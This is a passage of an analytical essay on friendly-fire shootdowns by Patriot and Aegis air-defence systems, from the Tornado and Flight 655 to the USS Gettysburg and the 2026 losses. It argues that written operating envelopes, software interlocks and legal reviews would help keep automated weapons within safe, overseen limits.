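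Hawley had been recommending better training since 2004, so he had a stake in that conclusion. But the Army's own evaluation centre agreed that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. The request to release the upgrade to units mostly left out these problems, and Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support it on the promise that they would be fixed later. Four years after the war, the Army was again relying on crews to operate a system that its tests had shown they could not yet handle.

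Hawley did report some progress. The Army was developing a simulator-based programme to give crews deliberate practice and make them think through unfamiliar situations, and it planned to prepare crews better for the tests of later upgrades.

The Army continued to upgrade Patriot for at least another decade. The table combines Hawley's account of PDB-6 with summaries by DOT&E.

| Upgrade | Main test | Some published results |
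|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | July to December 2006 | Intercepted ballistic and cruise missile targets; fratricides frequent |
| PDB-6.5 | Fiscal year 2010 | Flight tests with PAC-2 missiles in December 2009 and March 2010 succeeded |
| PDB-7 | Began in fiscal year 2012 | Test combined simulation, sustained operations and missile flights |
| PDB-8 | September 2016 to August 2017 (planned) | Intercepted all nine targets in related flight tests in fiscal year 2016 |

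Eight of the nine targets in 2016 were missiles and one was an aircraft. Hitting all nine is modest evidence that the system works against enemies, since a system that missed a quarter of its targets would do that well about one time in thirteen. The result provides no evidence about the safety of friendly aircraft, because every target was meant to be hit.

The test office, DOT&E, wrote in an assessment covering firings in 2004 and 2005 that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators loaded with realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". Such a trial could measure how often the computer misclassified friendly aircraft and how often crews caught the mistake. Among the tests with published details, PDB-6 came closest to such a trial, and it is the one in which fratricides recurred.

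### Mode 5 and a shared command system

Mode 5, a newer form of encrypted IFF, was meant to be the lasting fix for Mode 4. It was already in development when the Defense Science Board heard a briefing on it in February 2004. Work on the Patriot battery's side of the exchange was still going on twelve years later with the PDB-8 upgrade, which was meant to improve Patriot's combat identification and its IFF interrogator. By 2024 American warships were using Mode 5 in combat, though not always successfully.

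The board had also found that Patriot batteries were too isolated. It expected the Army to move Patriot fully into a new system, MEADS, by about 2015, with better links and radars that covered every direction. That move did not happen, and in 2016 the Army was still upgrading Patriot and flight-testing a separate command system for integrated air and missile defence that connects different radars and launchers over a common network.

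The Army approved this command system for full production in 2023. It addresses the isolation that contributed to the Tornado's loss, but a network can also spread mistaken labels, as happened with White's jet. That approval does not establish how often crews using the network would fire at friendly aircraft in air traffic like that of 2003.

Some of the obstacles to a shared picture were rules, which new equipment alone would not change. One briefing to the Defense Science Board concerned a ban on moving data in and out of the theatre and limits in the Pentagon's regulations on matching tracks.

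### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, the Navy faced an unwelcome test of how far Aegis and its crews had improved since the Vincennes. The test involved the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, had tried to attack Navy forces there more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times (2025).

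On 21 December the Truman's jets attacked targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Navy expected. Early on 22 December, local time, F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier when the Gettysburg's crew mistook two of them for cruise missiles and fired an SM-2 at each, about a minute apart.

The men in the first jet watched the missile rise from the ship and assumed it was meant for a drone. Then it turned towards them, and they ejected before it hit. The crew of the second jet lit their afterburners and stayed in the aircraft. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

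Almost every source of information that should have prevented this shootdown was in poor condition. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation, which found several intermittent faults in the ship's IFF. The system sometimes displayed old data, failed to display Mode 5 replies at all, or failed to match them with the network that combines radar data from different ships and aircraft.

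Link 16, the data link that ships and jets use to share their positions, had been failing for days and was down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

The sailors on watch, who had to interpret any missing IFF reply, did not know that the system was faulty. Others in the crew did, since several told investigators how often it had failed. Air Force Times quotes the investigators as saying that the watch had an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

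The Tornado's crew had also not known that their IFF was faulty. The Tornado did not reply, whereas the Super Hornets may well have answered every query without the ship displaying the replies. The two failures look the same to the person at the console. A Mode 5 reply is useful only if it reaches the screen, so a better transponder in the aircraft would not have solved the Gettysburg's problem.

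The watch also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. In the earlier formula for the share of alarms that are real, *ms*/(*ms* + *af*), this means setting *a*, the number of friendly flights, to zero. Every alarm then appears to be real, however unreliable the classification. The Gettysburg's crew labelled the two jets "unknown" when they should have labelled them friendly, and an unknown aircraft looked like an attacker because the watch thought no friendly ones were still flying.

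The confusion arose partly because the Gettysburg had spent little time with the forces it was protecting. It had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It reached the Red Sea on 18 December and took no part in planning the attack on Yemen. Not every unit had received the plan for the carrier's defensive aircraft. When commanders switched some attack jets to air defence that evening, the Gettysburg's captain was surprised enough to call his superiors. A strike group official told investigators that the ships had hurried through their joint training: "We never got the chance to say 'that does not work'".

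Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. A calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose three independent things protect a returning jet: its IFF reply, its position on the data link and an accurate flight plan on the ship. If each fails one time in ten, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If IFF and the link start to fail half the time, that rises to one in 40, which is 25 times as often. An officer who looked at either fault alone could reasonably decide that the other protections would still protect the jet.

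The investigation also blamed the captain, concluding that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, although people at several levels could have prevented it. According to The War Zone, key members of the crew did not follow the proper steps, and calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. On the carrier, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The Navy relieved the captain the following month.

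Faulty equipment cannot fully explain the shootdown. A senior officer said the IFF fault was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers, and that more than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting. The Gettysburg is the only one reported to have shot down a friendly jet. Other crews may have had better information from their strike groups, checked more carefully or been luckier. Still, a captain who knew his IFF was dropping replies would have had a strong reason to ask the carrier whether its jets were still in the air.

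U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak cohesion and a crew that did not speak up forcefully enough. It leaves out equipment failures, with no mention of IFF, Link 16 or the radar. The Army had done the reverse in its request to release PDB-6, playing down its crews' failures. Neither document gives outsiders a fair idea of what would have to change.

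Repairs were under way when the Navy released the investigation in December 2025. Officials told The War Zone that the Navy had spent over $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown and had started 15 training initiatives. They said the IFF software fix was still in progress across the fleet. They did not say how often the repaired system still loses a friendly reply. They also did not mention any new way to alert the watch when IFF stops working, which the Gettysburg's crew needed at least as much as more reliable software.

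### The losses of 2026

Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and all six crew members ejected safely. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming a weapon. A fighter probably shot them down. An American official told the Wall Street Journal that one F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), and Air Force Times (2026) also attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the inquiry was still open in September.

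On 4 December an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after another US aircraft targeted it by mistake. Two days later, the Pentagon's spokesman announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

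## What a written operating envelope would have had to contain

A written operating envelope is a list of conditions for commanders to check before letting a crew fire on a computer's classification. The repairs after the shootdowns changed software, displays, radios and training, but as far as the public record shows, they did not include such a list. In the three shootdowns, people relied on at least fourteen conditions that did not hold.

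| Condition | Assumed | Actual | Measurable beforehand? | Known beforehand? | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-like flight path (Tornado) | Only a missile flies it | A jet landing at Ali Al Salem flew it | Yes, with test descents | Misclassification was; this path is not on record | Patriot's programme managers |
| Mode 4 replies (Tornado) | Friendly aircraft answer | Mode 4 worked very poorly | Yes, in exercises | Yes | The Pentagon and the services |
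| Warning of IFF failure (Tornado) | The aircrew would know | Some power failures gave no warning | Yes, by cutting the power on the ground | No | RAF engineers |
| Mode 1 codes (Tornado) | Loaded | Missing | Yes, by looking | Probably, by the battery | Battery and battalion |
| Communications (Tornado) | Voice and data links | Radio relay through another battery | Yes | Yes | Battalion and land commander |
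| Air traffic (both Patriot cases) | Many missiles, few friendly aircraft | Over 4,000 friendly sorties per missile engaged | Roughly, from flying plans | Yes, by air planners | Air and land commanders |
| Missile tracks (F/A-18) | Each one is a missile | Some were false | Yes, by counting them | Yes | Army commanders in the region; Raytheon |
| Standby launchers (F/A-18) | Readying one only prepares it | In automatic mode, it fired | Yes | By the designers | Commanders who ordered standby |
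| Crew checks (both Patriot cases) | Crews catch false alarms | They missed two | Yes, in a simulator | Related errors were | Army trainers and testers |
| Time to identify (Flight 655) | A long approach over open sea | Seven minutes | Yes, from a chart | The distance was | Commanders who placed the ship |
| Tracks from Iran (Flight 655) | Hostile until proved otherwise | Airliners and fighters shared the airfield | Yes | Yes | Task force commander |
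| Radio warnings (Flight 655) | An innocent pilot would answer | Most went out on a channel he could not receive | Yes | Yes | Task force commander |
| IFF codes on the display (Flight 655) | They came from the selected aircraft | One probably came from the airfield | Yes, by test | Not on record | The Navy's equipment designers |
| Spoken reports (Flight 655) | They matched the screens | The report of a descent was false | Partly, in exercises | No | Rogers and those who trained his crew |

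The crews could have corrected very few of these conditions themselves. A Patriot crew could ask for the missing codes, and Rogers's officers could look at their screens, but programme managers, planners and senior commanders controlled most of the others. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which lists Hawley's study of Patriot among its references, states that when a system acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from its user to those who design, develop and test it.

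They also write that requirements for such systems are often too broad, incomplete or impossible to test. For example, nobody can test "Friendly aircraft answer IFF" until someone specifies how many aircraft have to answer, how often, and in which modes.

### The operational design domain

Engineers who work on automated cars already write statements of this kind. They call the result an operational design domain, a term from SAE International's J3016 standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry that takes its definition from an earlier version of the standard, defines the term as the operating conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". The limits can concern the environment, the place, the time of day, and the kinds of traffic or road that must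 be present or absent. A motorway driving feature might be limited to dry roads in daylight.

The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* explains that a developer must show that the car can drive safely within the stated conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by reducing the risk as far as it can, for instance by stopping. A developer who cannot show that the car is safe enough within the stated conditions may have to narrow them.

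Narrowing the operating conditions also works well for weapons. If testers could not show that Patriot distinguished anti-radiation missiles from jets coming in to land, the Army could have excluded anti-radiation missile alarms near friendly airfields from the operating envelope.

SAE's definition needs changing, though, because it covers what a system was designed for rather than what anyone has shown it can do. The US Army's 1997 manual assigned Patriot to counter all airborne threats at nearly all altitudes, so almost any airspace would have been within its domain under that definition.

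Other parts carry over less well, because several of the conditions that matter for a weapon involve other people's equipment and plans. A car's sensors can detect rain, but a Patriot battery cannot detect that a jet's transponder has lost power, because a missile would also send no reply.

A weapon may also have no safe state to fall back on. A car can pull over, but a battery that holds its fire may let a missile through. Handing control to a person helps only if that person has time and better information, and the crew in Kuwait had about a minute and the system's own display. Switching off the radar makes a battery harder for some anti-radiation missiles to find, but the battery then can't detect ballistic missiles either.

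An enemy may try to force a weapon outside its operating envelope. If a battery has to stop firing whenever its data link fails, the enemy can disable it by jamming the link. The written envelope therefore has to specify what a crew may still do outside it.

The British Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) addresses some of these problems. It applies the operational design domain to all British defence projects that include AI, including weapons. It defines the approved domain as the environment in which the AI has demonstrated acceptable performance, which is close to an operating envelope. Developers must test the system across the whole domain, including its edges, and show that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside the domain. Users must monitor the environment to check that the system is still within its domain. Where an enemy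 might force the system out of its domain, developers must consider whether it should shut down safely or keep operating.

In the cover note, the Ministry of Defence calls these rules an "aiming point or ideal end state" and says that many of the supporting tools are still in development. The directive might not have covered the Patriot of 2003, because its computer compared tracks with criteria that programmers had set.

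Others have made narrower proposals. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, recommends that early machine-learning software in aircraft stay fixed after training and operate only within a defined domain. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testers specify a bounded mission and behaviour for AI agents used in military command, and cites the practice in automated driving. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, had already proposed the same practice for AI in general and noted that nobody had yet extended it beyond cars.

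Diplomats have discussed similar limits without using the term "operating envelope". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asks states to restrict the targets, duration, area and scale of autonomous weapons, and to use them only where there are no civilians. A group of government experts under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons drafted comparable wording in its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), including limits on area and the number of engagements.

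These limits would help civilian traffic most. A ban on use near civilians would rule out a fully automatic weapon under the Gulf's airways, but it would not have protected the Tornado, because friendly military jets are not civilian. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the convention's members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that it is still undecided whether the instrument will be binding.

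### What a legal review needs to know

Lawyers who review weapons also depend on a statement of conditions. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, calls this obligation one of the few rules of the law of war that also apply in peacetime. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but a Defense Department directive requires a legal review before a weapon enters service, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020).

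A reviewer cannot examine every possible use of a weapon. The ICRC says the reviewer has to be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its "normal or expected circumstances and manner of use", so someone has to say what those are. For a cruiser expected to defend a carrier in the open ocean, the risk to airliners would hardly come up. But if the same ship and missiles were expected to be used in the Strait of Hormuz, the reviewer would have had to ask how a crew could recognise an airliner within seven minutes of take-off.

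The ICRC also says that a state must review a weapon again after a modification that changes how it works or its effects. Sending the Vincennes from the Pacific to the Gulf did not modify the ship, so that rule would not have required a new review. A written envelope would have given a separate reason for one, because a lawyer who had approved the ship for the open ocean would have known that the approval did not cover the Gulf.

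*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* points out that test results and tactical procedures also inform the legal review, and a reviewer can ask for corrections before approving a weapon. But a lawyer can make little use of a test result without knowing which conditions the testers tried.

A legal review would not have covered everything in the table. The rules that protect civilians do not protect an army's own pilots, so a lawyer had far more reason to ask about Flight 655 than about the Tornado. Evidence that a computer misclassifies jets as missiles would still matter to the lawyer, because the computer might misclassify an airliner the same way.

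### One page for the battery near Ali Al Salem

An envelope for the battery that shot down the Tornado has to start with the number of mistaken shots commanders will accept. Suppose they want the expected number of shots at targets misidentified as anti-radiation missiles to be below one for the whole war, and suppose, pessimistically, that each of the 41,000 coalition sorties includes one descent towards a Patriot battery.

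A mistaken shot then happens only if, in the same descent, the computer classifies the flight path as a missile's, the transponder fails to reply, and the crew approves the launch. If these events are independent and have probabilities *c*, *f* and *a*, the expected number of mistaken shots is 41,000 × *c* × *f* × *a*. With *c* and *f* at 1 in 100 and *a* at 1 in 10, that is 0.41.

Testers could check these limits with the rule of three. They would need 300 descents that produce no missile symbol, 300 friendly aircraft that all answer, and 30 false alarms, all of which the crew rejects. For some of the descents, testers could replay radar recordings of jets landing at the base, with the IFF replies removed, if the software allows it.

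The traffic limit follows from the same assumption. A total of 41,000 descents over 30 days, divided among 60 batteries, is about 23 a day for each battery.

The limit for the communications link depends on the minute the crew has to act. By Bertuccelli's estimates, the crew needs at least 30 seconds of it to check a target and prepare a launch, which leaves headquarters at most 30 seconds to answer a question about a track.

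The page below covers only self-defence against anti-radiation missiles and would expire after 24 hours. Ballistic missiles would need a separate page with looser limits, because failing to stop one could kill far more people.

| Entry | Limit | Battery on 22 March 2003 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Voice and data to the battalion; an answer about any track within 30 seconds | Radio relay through another battery | No |
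| IFF codes | Mode 4 keys and Mode 1 codes loaded | Mode 4 interrogator working; Mode 1 codes missing | No |
| IFF replies | The last 300 known friendly aircraft all answered | No published count; Mode 4 poor across the region | Not shown |
| Friendly traffic | At most 23 descents a day towards the battery | No published count | Not shown |
| Return routes | Planners have checked them against the battery's position and range | They had not | No |
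| Threat library | Only missiles Iraq might have; no missile symbol in 300 descents | Missiles from around the world | No |
| Crew | Rejected 30 of 30 false alarms mixed with real attacks, with a minute for each | Trained on generic threats, without a focus on false alarms | No |

Unless the battery has been shown to meet every entry, neither the computer nor the crew may fire at a supposed anti-radiation missile on the computer's classification alone. They need further evidence, such as confirmation from the battalion or a track that keeps heading for the radar after a jet would have levelled off.

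The rule has to include the crew because they launched the missile themselves. A ban on automatic mode would not have stopped them. The ICRC's proposed limits would not have applied either, since they cover only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

The last column of the table comes mainly from the Ministry of Defence's accident summary. Five of the entries would have barred the shot. Three of them, the return routes, the threat library and the crew's training, would have taken days or months to correct. But before the Tornado took off, a soldier could have found in minutes that the link and the codes were missing, and either fault alone would have barred the shot.

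A rule against firing on the computer's classification alone would probably have saved the aircraft. Without other evidence, the crew would have had to keep watching, and the RAF board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. Under the same rule, however, a real anti-radiation missile might have destroyed the radar. Commanders who knew that the battery could not safely defend itself could have asked a battery with better communications to cover its area.

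According to The Cove, the battery was operating under "weapons tight", an order that let it engage any target it identified as hostile. Missing communications equipment made identification much harder, but the order stayed the same. The article recommends adjusting such orders for isolated batteries. A written operating envelope would do that by making a battery's permission to fire depend on its communications link.

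### Conditions that are dangerous together

Limits that are each reasonable on their own can still permit a dangerous combination. If the share of silent transponders doubles to 2 in 100, the expected number of mistaken shots rises from 0.41 to 0.82, which is still below one. Doubling only the classification errors, or only the crew's mistaken approvals, has the same effect, but doubling all three raises the expected number to 3.3.

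One solution is to set every limit low enough to be safe when the other conditions are at their worst, as in the table. Another is to let one limit depend on another. If twice as many transponders are silent, for example, the battery could accept only half as many descents a day.

The multiplication also assumes that the failures are unrelated, but the battery's missing communications equipment may also be why it lacked the Mode 1 codes. The Cove describes the accident as a "swiss-cheese" effect, a common image in safety work in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. A planner could allow for shared causes by listing what each protection depends on and counting those that share a dependency as one.

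There is some evidence that it took a combination of failures to shoot down the Tornado. The Defense Science Board found that in some cases even a battery's connection to its own battalion was weak, yet very few batteries fired at friendly aircraft, so a weak link alone was apparently not enough. The envelope would have had to require a good link even though most batteries without one would shoot down nobody, because the link matters most when something else has failed.

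The seven entries, each met or not met, can combine in 128 ways, but testers don't need to try them all. Six well-chosen trials can cover every possible state of every pair of entries, and twelve can do the same for every group of three. Each trial might still need many flights to reveal a rare error, and the method can miss problems that arise only when four or more conditions combine. But the twelve trials would at least have included a battery with no data link facing a jet that was on a landing approach and not answering identification signals.

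### Faults that nobody can see

Requiring every friendly aircraft to have a working transponder would not have been enough. Neither the Tornado's crew nor the Patriot battery's crew knew that the Tornado's transponder had failed, so both could have said in good faith that the requirement was met.

Planners can limit how much a crew concludes from a missing IFF reply. If missiles never answer and a share *f* of friendly aircraft fail to answer, silence multiplies the odds that an object is a missile by 1/*f*. That factor is 100 if one friendly aircraft in 100 is silent, but only five if one in five is. If an aircraft is already known to have a dead transponder, its silence is not evidence. The crew therefore needs to know *f*, and the envelope's entry for IFF replies gives an upper limit for it.

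That entry also covers faults nobody has thought of, because a test of 300 replies detects a missing reply whatever the cause, be it a power failure, an old key or a badly placed antenna. The test works only for faults common enough to appear in 300 tries, and would probably miss a fault in one aircraft out of thousands.

A recent transponder reply is the best protection for a single aircraft. The check after take-off that the head of RAF Strike Command requested would probably have revealed the Tornado's fault. If transponders fail on average once in 500 flying hours, the chance of a new failure during a four-hour flight after a successful check is about 0.8 percent, just within the limit of 1 in 100.

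The head of Strike Command also wanted the Tornado's IFF modified so that every kind of failure would trigger a cockpit warning, according to the Ministry of Defence. The crew could then follow the existing procedures for a failed IFF. But even this repair depends partly on the link, because a battery that cannot receive messages would not learn of the failure.

### The objection from hindsight

Investigators can explain almost any accident by saying that the equipment was used outside its assumed conditions, so this explanation gives no guidance about the next accident. They can find whatever was unusual and add it to a list of conditions the equipment was assumed not to face. If the Tornado had been flying in a sandstorm, for example, the list would include sandstorms.

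A stricter test can separate real conditions from those invented afterwards. A condition passes if, before the event, someone had said that safe use depended on it, someone could have measured it, and there was a record of its actual state or of the problem. In the table, "no record" means that no such evidence is public.

| Condition | Named? | Measurable? | Documented? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
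| Missile-like flight path | Yes | Yes | Only in general | Partial pass |
| Mode 4 replies | Yes | Yes | Yes, from exercises | Pass |
| Warning of IFF failure | No | Yes | No | Fail |
| Mode 1 codes | Probably | Yes | No record | Fail |
| Communications | Yes | Yes | Presumably, in unit records | Pass |
| Air traffic | No record | Roughly | Flying plans only | Fail |
| Missile tracks | Yes | Yes | Yes, in tests | Pass |
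| Standby launchers | No record | Yes | No record | Fail |
| Crew checks | Yes | Yes | Yes, in tests | Pass |
| Time to identify | No record | Yes | Distance only | Fail |
| Tracks from Iran | Yes | Yes | Yes, in orders and the timetable | Pass |
| Radio warnings | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the task force's briefing | Pass |
| IFF codes on the display | No record | Yes | No record | Fail |
| Spoken reports | No | Partly | No | Fail |

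Of the fourteen conditions, six could have been listed before the events, one could have been listed in part, and seven could not. Each shootdown involved at least two of the six, so the argument for an envelope does not depend on hindsight for any of them. But a list written beforehand would have been much shorter than one written afterwards.

The communications result is the least certain of the passes. No record of the missing equipment is public, but it was on its way from the United States and the battery was using a relay instead, so people must have known it was missing.

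Air traffic is the most surprising omission. The Defense Science Board pointed out after the war that it explains a great deal about Patriot's performance. Planners knew there would be many sorties, but no public document from before the war shows that anyone treated their number as a limit on how Patriot could be used. The Army may have had such a limit, since many of the documents are classified. The time available to identify an aircraft is a similar omission. Anyone could measure the distance to Bandar Abbas, but nobody is known to have set a minimum time.

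The evidence for the passes is also partly second-hand. The Defense Science Board wrote after the war that many exercises had shown Mode 4's weakness, and Hawley summarised Patriot's old test reports years later. Hindsight could have made the warnings seem clearer to both than they were at the time. But a former Pentagon testing chief's 1995 findings on incompatible data links are independent evidence that the services knew of related problems.

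Even a condition that passes may not have stood out in advance. Armies document many faults that never kill anyone, and a commander who restricted every battery with a known fault might have had few left to defend the troops. Checking this would require filling in the same page for the other batteries in the war and counting how many would have failed, and nobody has published such a count.

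## Making the limits hold in combat

The Vincennes entered Iranian waters in 1988 despite a written limit, and the admiral in charge did not know. Such a limit holds only if someone who can act on a breach learns of it in time.

Commanders, planners and engineers have six chances to enforce a limit, some of them months before a launch and one in the last second.

| Point | What goes in | Who or what decides | On breach | Shootdown it might have prevented |
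|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the system | Tested conditions, the map, expected traffic | Senior commanders | Move it, add safeguards or accept the risk in writing | Flight 655 |
| Daily check | State of links, codes and crew | Battalion | Permission to fire narrows | Tornado |
| Choice of mode | Size of the attack, friendly traffic | Battalion commander | Return to semi-automatic | F/A-18 |
| Software block | Signals from the equipment itself | Computer, unless an officer overrides it | Launch command does not work | Tornado |
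| Return routes | Battery positions, airfield approaches | Air planners | Reroute aircraft or restrict the battery | Tornado |
| Standing a unit down | Reports of breaches and near misses | Air commander | Unit loses permission to fire | F/A-18 |

### Sending a system where it is needed

A limit is hard to apply at this stage because it can conflict with the reason for sending the ship. Admiral Crowe argued for sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf because no other American ship was better at stopping Iran's Silkworm missiles. Suppose the Navy had required at least 15 minutes to identify an aircraft. At a closing speed of 5.5 nautical miles a minute, and with a decision due when the aircraft was ten miles away, the Vincennes would have had to stay about 93 miles from Bandar Abbas, twice as far as it was. From there it could not have protected ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

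A less capable ship would not have made the airliner safer, because a frigate in the same spot would have had the same seven minutes to identify the plane and a weaker defence against Silkworm missiles.

Commanders could have required the cruiser, when working close to the airport, either to have live information on civil departures or to get a second ship's agreement before firing at an aircraft from Bandar Abbas. The United States could hardly count on Iran for the information, but controllers on the Arab side of the Gulf also had Flight 655's details. The second ship could have been the Sides, which was 18 miles away and whose captain had already decided that the aircraft was no threat to his own ship.

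In 2003 the United States provided up to 40 Patriot fire units and four coalition nations provided another 22, according to the Defense Science Board. An American limit on where batteries could go would not have covered those 22 unless the nations that provided them had agreed to it.

### Daily checks and automatic mode

The daily check could have caught the missing link and codes near Ali Al Salem. Its result should go to the battalion, because a battery commander who would lose permission to fire by reporting a fault has a reason to call it minor. The battalion could also test the link itself by sending a coded message for the battery to repeat. If the battery did not answer, the battalion would treat the link as broken, even if the battery had reported that it worked.

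How often crews should check the equipment depends on how often it fails. If it fails at random, on average once every *H* hours, and crews check it every *T* hours, it has an undetected fault about *T*/(2*H*) of the time. Equipment that fails every 500 hours on average would have an undetected fault about 2.4 percent of the time with daily checks, and about 1 percent with checks every ten hours.

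The choice of mode mattered most in the shootdown of Lieutenant White, because in semi-automatic mode the order to ready the launchers would have readied them without firing. A different mode would have made no difference to the Tornado or Flight 655, because people launched the missiles that hit them.

One possible rule is to allow automatic mode only when missiles arrive faster than a crew can handle them. Bertuccelli estimates that a crew needs at least 30 seconds for each target and may have only 45 seconds' warning of a short-range missile, so two missiles arriving together would justify automatic mode. But the fifteen supposed missiles on Echo Battery's screen would also have met this rule, and the battery would have switched to automatic just when its display was least reliable.

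The evidence for switching to automatic therefore has to come from outside the battery. Such evidence existed in 2003, at least after the fact. The Defense Science Board counted eight intercepts as certain successes because enough other sensors had observed them. It is not clear whether those sensors could have confirmed a launch to the batteries within seconds, but a test could answer that.

### Blocking a launch in software

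An interlock is a control that prevents an action until certain conditions are met, such as the one that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. Patriot's computer could check every few seconds whether the data link was passing messages and whether the battery had its IFF codes. If either check failed, the computer would block the launch command against any target classified as an anti-radiation missile. An officer could override the block with a separate action, which the computer would record.

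The interlock would have stopped the first attempt to fire at the Tornado. The crew believed a missile was coming at them and might still have overridden it, but they would have had to read why the computer had blocked the shot. If crews overrode nine blocks in ten, the interlock would prevent only one mistaken shot in ten.

A check on links and codes would probably not have saved White, because the units tracking his jet were in contact and all believed it was a missile. A different interlock might have saved him by keeping the launchers from firing until an operator had opened the tab that showed the target's speed. On the Vincennes, an interlock could have kept the firing key locked until the captain's own screen showed a plot of the aircraft's height. Glancing at the plot would have added very little to the six minutes of tracking.

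The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, a September 2026 commentary, argues that hard-coding human control would protect people better than new definitions of autonomous weapons. Hard-coded control would have helped White, but people already controlled the shots at the Tornado and Flight 655. Those crews needed an interlock that made them look at a particular piece of evidence before they could fire.

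Interlocks can also miss faults. Software could easily have detected the three-hour failure of the Gettysburg's Link 16. The fault in the ship's IFF would have been harder to detect, because the system dropped some replies and displayed others. It would have passed a test that only checked whether the equipment was switched on.

### Routes for returning aircraft

A protected return route works partly by keeping friendly aircraft from flying straight at a battery. If an aircraft's course will take it past a radar at a distance *L*, the angle between its heading and the direction to the radar is arcsin(*L*/*R*) at range *R*. With *L* at five kilometres, the angle is about 14 degrees at a range of 20 kilometres and 30 degrees at ten. An anti-radiation missile has to keep heading for the radar, so a growing angle is evidence that the object is not such a missile, whether or not it has a working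 transponder.

Planners have to redraw the route whenever a battery moves, so the Army has to tell them about each move. If a pilot has to leave the route because of damage or low fuel, controllers need a way to warn the batteries along the new path. The battery that shot down the Tornado could have received that warning only by radio relay.

An enemy who learned the route could fly along it. Planners can change the route often, and crews should still be allowed to fire at an aircraft inside it, but only if they have evidence of an attack besides the computer's classification.

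Ships can apply the same geometry to airways. If the Vincennes had been ten miles from the centre of Flight 655's route, instead of about one, an airliner on the centre line and 20 miles from the ship would have been heading 30 degrees away from it. The Sides had a similar advantage. But a rule about airways would probably not have held during a chase, since the order about Iranian waters didn't.

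### Taking away permission to fire

During the 2003 war, the limits were enforced most strictly after White's death. According to Hawley, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its controlling authority. Hawley wrote that there was often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile landed, so the order in effect "took Patriot out of the fight".

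Patriot crews did not fire again during the war. Hawley wrote that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles for them to shoot at. The restriction therefore did no harm, but the Air Force could not have known that when it gave the order. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

If the Air Force had acted after the Tornado was lost, White would probably have lived. The two shootdowns were about ten days apart, and at the war's average rate, three ballistic missiles would have threatened defended areas in that time. A narrower order, withdrawing only permission to fire at supposed anti-radiation missiles, would have kept the defence against those three. It would not have saved White, because the batteries mistook his jet for a ballistic missile.

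### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets the main American rules on such weapons. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, as Patriot can in automatic mode, and those that attack only targets an operator has selected. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, after all three shootdowns.

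The directive requires realistic tests, training and procedures that together give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete each engagement within time, area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get the operator's input before continuing.

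The limits on area and operating conditions improve on the Department of Defense's 2012 wording, which mentioned only a time limit. But the 2012 text required the tests and training to "ensure" these results. Scharre (2023), who had helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, called the new wording a softer requirement.

The clause about stopping or asking would have made little difference with the weapons as they were in 2003. The crew that fired on the Tornado had already given its approval. The clause enforces limits that people have written in a form a computer can check, so in White's case the computer would have stopped only if someone had programmed it with a limit that the engagement broke, such as a minimum speed for a missile.

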